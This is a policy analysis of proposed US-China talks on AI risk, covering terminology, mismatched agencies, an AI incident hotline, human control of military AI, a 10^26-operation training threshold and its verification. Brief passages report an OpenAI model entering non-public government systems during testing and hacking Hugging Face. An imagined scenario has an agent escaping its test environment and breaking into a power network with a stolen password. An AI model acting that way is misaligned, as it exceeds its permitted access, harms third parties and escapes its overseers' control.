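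Technical talks would still help more with this obstacle than with any other, because specialists can replace a vague word with a description of what a model does in a particular test. Before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, aisafetychina reported. China could start from version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025. The framework covers loss of control, as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. After the specialists agreed on definitions, each delegation would need its leaders to confirm that they understood the words in the same way.

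Secrecy limits what the two governments could agree on. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for deciding which models have dangerous cyber abilities. Companies may volunteer a model for government testing up to 30 days before release. The benchmark for judging models is classified because publishing it could reveal American methods of attack and defence. American officials would have to discuss dangerous models with China without saying exactly what makes a model count as dangerous.

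### Agencies without counterparts

Paul Triolo has argued that overlapping agencies on both sides will make the dialogue difficult. Asia Society's June 2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, develops this into what it calls an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test a frontier model are usually not the people who can make decisions.

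In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most expertise. It tests models under voluntary agreements with the leading companies but cannot stop a release. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The national cyber director's office and the National Security Agency both wanted a leading role in assessing models. The Treasury had the president's authority to deal with China, but it had little experience with AI and a small staff.

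Authority over AI is just as scattered in China. The Cyberspace Administration registers AI services before release, but it mainly regulates online content and data. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but cannot direct the ministries for industry, planning or security. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that does not test models itself.

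| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI | Separate institutions such as the Shanghai AI Lab |
| Clearing AI services for release | No agency with the power to refuse, as of June 2026 | Cyberspace Administration |
| Judging cyber threats | National Security Agency, national cyber director, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
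| Classified tests for help with nuclear weapons | Energy Department laboratories, since April 2024 | No known equivalent |
| Talking to the other government | Treasury in 2026; National Security Council and State Department in 2024 | Vice Premier He Lifeng in 2026; Foreign Ministry in 2024 |

If the United States sent CAISI, China would have no direct counterpart and would have to decide which laboratory could speak for the government. If both sent their best cyber experts, many would come from intelligence services that spy on each other. The US Energy Department has the strongest expertise on nuclear misuse, but its specialists might have no Chinese counterparts to compare methods with. Chinese researchers also argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, but American officials easily interpret requests for access as attempts to obtain the technology.

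Asia Society argues that the Geneva dialogue collapsed mainly because it was staffed by generalists, and warns that leaders' support without capable agencies "produces a channel, not a process". That probably gives too little weight to politics. The Trump administration was hostile to the idea of AI safety when it took office, and a better-staffed dialogue might have ended too. But the briefing is persuasive about what happens after leaders agree to talk. Each government needs someone to answer the other's questions, and in June neither had decided who that would be.

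Leaders can fix part of this more easily than specialists, who cannot promote their own agencies. Each president could name one official to lead, attach the testers to that official's delegation and order the other agencies to cooperate. In China, Cai Qi might be able to do this on Xi's behalf, because he is effectively Xi's chief of staff and sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration. The expertise would take longer to build. According to the briefing, the talks would probably need at least one to two years to produce a workable arrangement, with technical exchanges under political supervision.

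### What former negotiators think is feasible

Kimmel's survey, published in ChinaTalk shortly before the September summit, is a rare attempt to ask people with experience on which subjects talks could progress despite these obstacles. The respondents were seven former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six Track II and AI safety participants. They rated twelve subjects from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress) and for value (the subject's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

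Four subjects came out ahead when Kimmel combined the two ratings:

- AI's potential to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk, which Biden and Xi had already discussed

The first three avoid most of the obstacles above, since neither country would fall behind by keeping a terrorist from making a virus.

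The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software, but software repair was not among the leading four. Kimmel thought a statement of principles might help with software repair, but that it would require close cooperation. The Track II and safety group was more optimistic about nearly every subject and also considered the subjects more urgent.

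Thirteen people are too few for a precise ranking. Changing one person's rating from 2 to 4 would raise the average by almost 0.3 among the seven former officials and by a third of a point among the other six. With twelve subjects and two ratings for each, some differences between the groups would appear by chance. Kimmel, a former diplomat, recruited all the former officials through professional contacts and the others through contacts and referrals, so respondents may share his outlook. All the officials were American. Chinese officials might have ranked a different subject first or asked why chips were not on the list.

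The gap in optimism between the former officials and the Track II participants is more believable than the ranking of subjects, because it appeared across nearly the whole list and has a plausible cause. The former officials had seen Beijing cancel talks and fill meetings with complaints, while most Track II participants have dealt with Chinese experts who wanted to take part. Neither experience is a reliable guide to a dialogue that the two presidents have ordered but whose members nobody has named.

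Kimmel recommends starting with a working group on one or two subjects. It would begin with information sharing that requires little of either country and move on to closer cooperation if that went well. He also wants Washington to invite public comments on the agenda, as it did for the Board of Trade, because companies and researchers outside government hold much of the knowledge about AI risks. Among other things, he would ask them which safety efforts would be less successful without the other country's government.

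## What technical negotiators would have to settle: alerts, human control and limits on training

A working group like the one Kimmel proposes would eventually have to draft written texts, and the easiest would explain how the promised incident channel works. A promise to keep humans in control of military force would be harder to draft, and a limit on training AI models would be harder still. Specialists could write most of each text, but all three would involve choices that only their leaders can make.

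### Earlier hotlines

The Cuban missile crisis persuaded Washington and Moscow that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. According to Ruhl (2024) in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Anatoly Dobrynin recalled handing urgent telegrams to a messenger and praying that he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the Western Union office. In June 1963 the two governments signed a short memorandum setting up a direct line. It carried typed messages rather than speech, and each government wrote in its own language. A technical annex specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and the exchange of teleprinters.

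The memorandum required each government to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. It did not define an emergency or oblige anyone to reply. In a second, more specific agreement in 1971, each government promised to report at once any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to give advance notice of some missile launches. Ruhl suggests adapting the launch-notice clause to AI, so that each country would warn the other of major training runs and new AI-enabled weapons.

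The United States and China already have two hotlines. In April 1998 their foreign ministers announced a secure telephone link between the presidents, and in February 2008 the two militaries agreed to add the Defense Telephone Link, according to War on the Rocks. Neither has a good record. Calls on the presidential line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, provisional recommendations by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

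In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, but the Chinese military refused to connect the call. China's defence ministry said a few days later that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Fortune (2023) gave two reasons for such silences. Chinese leaders decide by slow consultation, so generals cannot talk in real time, and they suspect that Americans use hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

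But the defence line has reportedly helped at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley used the line to reassure his counterpart, Ruhl writes. China had something to learn from that call, whereas in 1999, 2001 and 2023 it considered itself the injured party and had little wish to hear an American explanation. An AI alert is more likely to get through if it contains information that the recipient needs.

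### What counts as an incident

Bessent has said that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models, but public statements do not define "serious", EconoTimes reported. Two existing proposals show how much depends on the definition.

*Incident reporting*, a short policy proposal, would give a government 48 hours to report an AI failure that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or badly disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. A duty officer could apply these thresholds quickly. But they are so low that a driverless taxi crash or one successful fraud with a cloned voice would qualify, and officials who received such alerts every day would soon stop reading them.

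Elmgren and Koh's much narrower definition covers only a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This excludes the taxi and the fraud, but also most near misses.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a similar Chinese service, Elmgren and Koh's definition would not require an alert, because nobody would have needed a large-scale response. But Chinese officials who discovered the intrusion themselves might well have suspected American spying.

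If the channel is mainly meant to prevent misunderstanding, a better trigger would be whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack. Engineers can establish what a model did and what it could have accessed, but leaders would have to agree to report failures that harmed nobody.

The phrase "its models" is also ambiguous. A criminal in a third country might run a Chinese open-source model on chips rented from an American company, and neither government would be eager to report the incident as its own. Negotiators could ask whichever government learns of it first to send the alert, but the sender might then reveal what its intelligence services can see.

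Elmgren and Koh would exclude deliberate attacks by either government from the channel. That is sensible, but in the first hours nobody may know who was responsible, so the alert form would need a box for "cause unknown".

Each government also depends on what companies tell it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers harms that AI systems cause to people's safety and rights, but deliberately excludes cases in which outsiders compromise a system. A country that used that scope for its domestic reporting would need another way to learn that someone had stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such a theft is one of the emergencies Elmgren and Koh have in mind. They concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but think waiting for it to mature would take too long.

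### Who answers, how fast, and what they may leave out

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department handle the American end, with technical support from CAISI. The department already runs the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. China's Foreign Ministry could be the counterpart, with support from the Cyberspace Administration, or the latter could lead because it has more technical staff. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts.

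Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, by contrast, wants a dedicated military hotline. He fears that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country would mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A Foreign Ministry official could do little about that in time. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with separate groups for civilian and military matters. They would leave military AI in the physical world, such as drones, to the existing defence channels.

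Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as their model and argue that narrow, regular talks can last when both countries see some benefit. China's cancellation of meetings under the agreement in 2022 counts against their argument, though the meetings had continued for many years before that.

The text would also have to set a deadline for replies. The Defense Telephone Link is no guide, because it takes 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. A practical rule would separate three replies that officials often treat as one:

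- a receipt, which a machine can send within a minute
- answers to technical questions, which a duty officer could give within hours
- the government's political response, which may take days

Engineers can estimate how soon they need answers to contain a given failure. But the duty officer can answer only if his superiors have authorised him beforehand, and in China that authority would probably have to come from Xi. The presidents could usefully settle this at a summit, since approving the authorisation takes a minute and no specialist has the power to do it.

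Operators also need practice. American and Soviet technicians tested their hotline every hour, partly by sending each other passages of literature. Workshop slides in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal reports of particular incidents. Elmgren and Koh want the same channel to carry both, so that its staff know each other before an emergency.

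The most delicate question is what a government may withhold from an alert. Elmgren and Koh's channel would be voluntary, so either government could leave out anything it liked. Their proposal would limit messages to technical facts and exclude intelligence and accusations. A useful alert would still have to describe what the system did, what it affected, whether anyone had stopped it and what the recipient should look for. The sender could reasonably leave out how the model works and how its own agencies learned of the problem.

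### An imagined alert

Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent during a test one Friday night in winter, when Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington.

| Washington | Beijing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 21:00 | Saturday 10:00 | Monitoring software detects that the agent has left its test environment |
| 21:40 | 10:40 | Engineers shut it down and find that it used a stolen password to enter a Chinese power company's network |
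| 22:30 | 11:30 | The developer tells CAISI that it can't rule out a second copy |
| 23:15 | 12:15 | The power company finds the intrusion and reports an American cyberattack to the Ministry of State Security |
| Saturday 00:30 | 13:30 | The State Department sends an alert, and Beijing's system returns a receipt |
| 02:30 | 15:30 | A Chinese duty officer asks whether the agent could change settings or only read files |
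| 04:00 | 17:00 | Washington answers and sends a list of network addresses to block |

Most of the political decisions fall between 22:30 and 00:30. CAISI's engineers can explain what the stolen password allowed the agent to do, but someone else has to decide whether to alert Beijing before the engineers have found any second copy. The National Security Agency might object to sending the network addresses because it was secretly watching the same power company. If the alert needed White House approval, it might arrive after the Ministry of State Security had recommended a response.

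The duty officer in Beijing now has two conflicting accounts. He can ask his technical question about settings without accepting the American account. But under the system Freeman describes, he might wait days before asking anything. If Washington had instead requested a call on the Defense Telephone Link at 00:30 on Saturday, it could not have expected one before 00:30 on Monday.

The alert also can't prove its main claim, that the intrusion was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The list of addresses is more convincing, because it helps the power company find and remove the agent, and a deliberate attacker would want to keep its access. If Washington withholds more information to protect its secrets, Beijing has less reason to believe the rest of the alert.

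Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the September plan for a channel has no means of enforcement or verification, which makes it fairly easy to accept. Each government would only need to find the other's warnings useful enough to read, without having to trust the other's promises.

### What "major" and "involved" could mean

If Trump and Xi did agree in Shenzhen, as Bessent reported, that a human must be involved in major military operations, technical negotiators would have to define "involved" and "major military operations".

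If officials defined a "major" operation by the number of troops or weapons, the definition would exclude an attack on a missile-warning network by three people with a computer. If they instead included every operation that needs a senior commander's approval, either government could shrink the category by letting junior officers approve more. A definition based on expected deaths would depend on hurried forecasts.

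A list of targets avoids most of these problems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or its strategic infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems by itself, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Specialists could draw up such a list, although it would reveal which targets each government worries about most. Leaders would have to decide what to leave off. China, for example, might refuse any wording that covered operations against Taiwan.

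"Involved" is harder to define. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not set one level for every weapon. China told UN weapons talks in 2022 that unacceptable autonomous weapons combine several features, including operating without human control throughout a mission and being impossible to stop. A weapon with an off switch might therefore fall outside China's definition. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise the two countries could use the same words to justify quite different weapons.

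The table applies four possible meanings to three hard cases.

| What "involved" requires | Missile defence | Drone swarm | AI-chosen target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person orders the operation | Met when a commander turns on automatic mode | Met at launch | Met when a commander orders the campaign |
| A person approves each attack | Often too slow | Too slow for a large swarm | Met, even if the reviewer approves everything |
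| A person can stop the attack | Met only if someone has time to react | Depends on a radio link that the enemy will try to jam | Met until the weapon is out of reach |
| A person checks the evidence before each attack | Rarely possible | Rarely possible | Possible with enough staff and time |

A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second comes over the horizon about 30 kilometres from a ship and hits it 100 seconds later. At 900 metres a second it takes 33 seconds, and several may arrive together. If a person had to approve each defensive shot, a navy would risk losing the ship. Negotiators would probably exempt defence against incoming missiles from a human approval requirement, but would then have to decide whether the exemption covered firing at the aircraft or launcher the missiles came from.

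Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee much judgement either. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators who chose to fire had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry.

Human control of drone swarms is difficult because there are so many decisions to make. If 500 drones each find a target and an operator spends ten seconds on each, the approvals take 83 minutes. Ten operators could finish in just over eight minutes, but drones near air defences may not survive that long. One compromise would let a person approve an area, a period and a type of target, and let the drones select targets within those limits. Engineers can test how reliably a drone recognises the permitted type, but governments would have to decide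 how many mistakes to accept.

Target lists look easier because a person usually has time to review them, but a long list can leave little time for each target. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom an AI system had marked as a target. The Israeli army said its analysts examined each target independently. Both accounts include a human in the process, so a text that required only human involvement would allow either practice.

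AI may also influence a decision long before anyone approves an attack. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations and support for commanders' decisions among AI's military uses. A general who chooses freely among three options may not know which others the software discarded.

A promise about human involvement would not cover some accidents. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) asks what should happen if autonomous drone ships from the two countries collide. Nobody has launched an operation in that case, so the promise does not apply. Rules for avoiding collisions would help more, and so would an alert that a ship had malfunctioned.

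### Why nobody could see a violation

Satellites could count missile silos in 1972, but they can't tell whether a missile launcher needs an operator's approval to fire, because that may depend on one software setting. An army could show inspectors a launcher that required human approval and change the setting after they left.

If a battery fired at twenty targets within two seconds, it would be firing too fast for a person to have approved each shot. But that evidence would appear only in combat, and it would not distinguish a forbidden attack from permitted missile defence. The two militaries could also keep tamper-proof records of who approved what, and show them to each other after an accident. But those records would reveal the range of their sensors and the way they fight, so neither is likely to share them.

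Still, the promise might have some effect without inspection, because commanders have their own reasons to want weapons they can control. Specialists could compare how each military trains its operators and when it allows automatic firing. CNAS suggests starting with nuclear operations and letting working-level experts define concretely what the 2024 statement on human control requires. That would be useful preparation, since Lora Saalman of SIPRI found signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

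### A training threshold of 10^26 operations

A limit on training would at least start with a numerical threshold, and the most familiar one is 10^26 arithmetic operations. Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to report training runs above that size, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The number of chips such a run needs follows from how fast they work. Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision companies often use for training. It spends much of its time waiting for data, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 4×10^14. Over 100 days, one chip performs:

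4×10^14 operations per second × 86,400 seconds per day × 100 days ≈ 3.5×10^21 operations

Dividing 10^26 by 3.5×10^21 gives about 29,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would need around 40 megawatts, so the data centre would be hard to hide.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers in the model) for every token (a word or part of one) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just pass the threshold of 10^26 operations.

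A patient developer, or one with better chips, would need a much smaller site.

| Chips | Length of training | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4×10^14 useful operations per second | 100 days | 29,000 |
| 4×10^14 | 200 days | 14,500 |
| Five times as fast | 100 days | 5,800 |
| Five times as fast | 200 days | 2,900 |

Specialists would have to settle how to count the computing operations used in training. Chips can do more operations per second at lower precision, so the text would need to specify whether a low-precision operation counts as much as a high-precision one. It would also have to cover the operations that developers use to generate artificial training data and to train a model further after the main run.

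Leaders would have to choose the number, and 10^26 may already be too low for a ceiling. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that some American models had passed it. A ceiling at that level would bar companies from training more models of that size, while the United States would keep the ones it had. A ceiling far above China's computing capacity would restrain only American companies. A threshold of 10^26 could work better as a trigger for notification, along the lines Ruhl suggests, because neither country would have to stop training any models.

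### What the threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using 1.25×10^25 operations in two years. The ceiling would have to fall every year to have the same effect, so the treaty would need a procedure for revising it. The Geneva experts of 1958 did not provide one for their network of control posts. Distillation can also give a small model much of a larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation.

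Splitting a run across sites would make it harder to detect. A developer could replace one data centre of 29,000 chips with 29 sites of 1,000 chips, each drawing only about 1.4 megawatts. The connections between distant sites are slow, but newer methods let each group of chips work alone for long periods before combining results. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on one trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. This showed that the method works, but by the rule of thumb the training took 6×10^22 operations, and a secret run at the threshold of 10^26 would need about 1,700 times as many.

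A limit on training also does not cover the computation a finished model uses when it runs. Many recent models solve harder problems if they have longer to reason. The model in the example above needs roughly two trillion operations to produce one token. At the same rate of useful work, the chips that trained it could produce 50 trillion tokens in another 100 days, enough for five million tasks of ten million tokens each. A government could stay under the limit and still run a very large number of AI agents on military planning or AI research. Counting this computation too would solve this problem, but it would bring ordinary commercial services under the treaty.

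### Checking a limit on training

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. "Plan A", an American proposal that Kimmel criticises as unrealistic, would have the two countries declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. Satellites and electricity records could help check the declarations for large sites, but they would not show whether the chips were training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

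In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers are complying with limits on training. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and repeat short parts of the training to check the record.

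Random checks can detect cheating even when inspectors examine only a small share of the chips. If a country declared one million chips and secretly used 29,000 of them for a forbidden training run, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 29,000. But the calculation assumes that the fingerprints are genuine and that the 29,000 chips are on the declared list. If the country had smuggled them in or built them in secret, inspectors could examine every declared chip and find nothing.

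Later work tries to make the chips more trustworthy. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues described a processor that would monitor an AI chip and check that it was following agreed rules, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The same year, Mauricio Baker and colleagues set out six approaches in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Some use security features in the chips, some attach separate monitoring devices to them, and others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The approaches are largely independent, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

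The casing is particularly difficult because it would have to resist tampering by a government that owned the building and had years to work on it. Existing chips lack the new features, so countries would have to modify or replace them. They would also have to agree on who makes the monitor. Washington and Beijing would each probably distrust a device from the other country that reported on its data centres. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip.

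Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, still described the science of verification as "nascent" in September 2026. Singer was unsure what was technically possible or which tools would be most useful. Dario Amodei has proposed an approach that needs no new hardware, in which independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access to unreleased models, records and internal messages. American evaluators might be acceptable at an American company, but Chinese evaluators at Anthropic, or American ones at DeepSeek, would learn the secrets that each government wants to protect.

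Better tools would reduce the uncertainty, but leaders would still have to judge what chance of detection was high enough, as they did in the test-ban talks.

### Talking about the pace

Since neither government could verify a limit yet, the Center for American Progress proposed that they begin by discussing one. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared shortly before the September talks. "Pacing" means slowing development enough for safety work to keep up, and some 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for the tools to do it. The think tank wanted American officials to open with a technical briefing on a recent case in which OpenAI's models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and to let the Chinese ask questions. It then suggested five results:

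- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a narrow definition of the threats that would justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control
- a statement by Trump and Xi about the risk of losing control of AI

The definition is the most interesting item because it borrows an idea from Beijing. In late August, the state broadcaster CCTV called for distinguishing "a genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition. If specialists could agree on a few dangerous abilities and how to test for them, the two governments would at least know when to talk about slowing down. Agreement would be harder because Washington keeps its benchmark for cyber abilities secret.

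CCTV also demanded that any rules bind American companies, including Anthropic. The think tank replied that Washington already restricted American models more tightly than Chinese ones, since it had temporarily taken Anthropic's models off the market while exempting Chinese open-source models from its testing framework. This is a fair answer about unequal treatment, but it does less to address CCTV's demand for published rules and outside audits, because the administration kept its framework secret.

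Publishing safety research requires the least trust. The think tank argued that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies could use the research to make their open-source models safer.

Leicht pointed out that even American companies had not agreed on what to measure. They could pace development by limiting what models can do, how much computing power goes into new ones, or what share of their resources goes to research rather than existing products. Each choice would favour different companies, and the two governments would have the same argument on a larger scale.

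The September summit produced a promise of alerts and a date for more talks, but nothing on the pace of AI development. On 8 September Bessent had said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The following week, after Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower development, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering. Singer thinks Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Center for American Progress hoped that Bessent's remark left room for a pause if China agreed to one, but Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" makes that doubtful.
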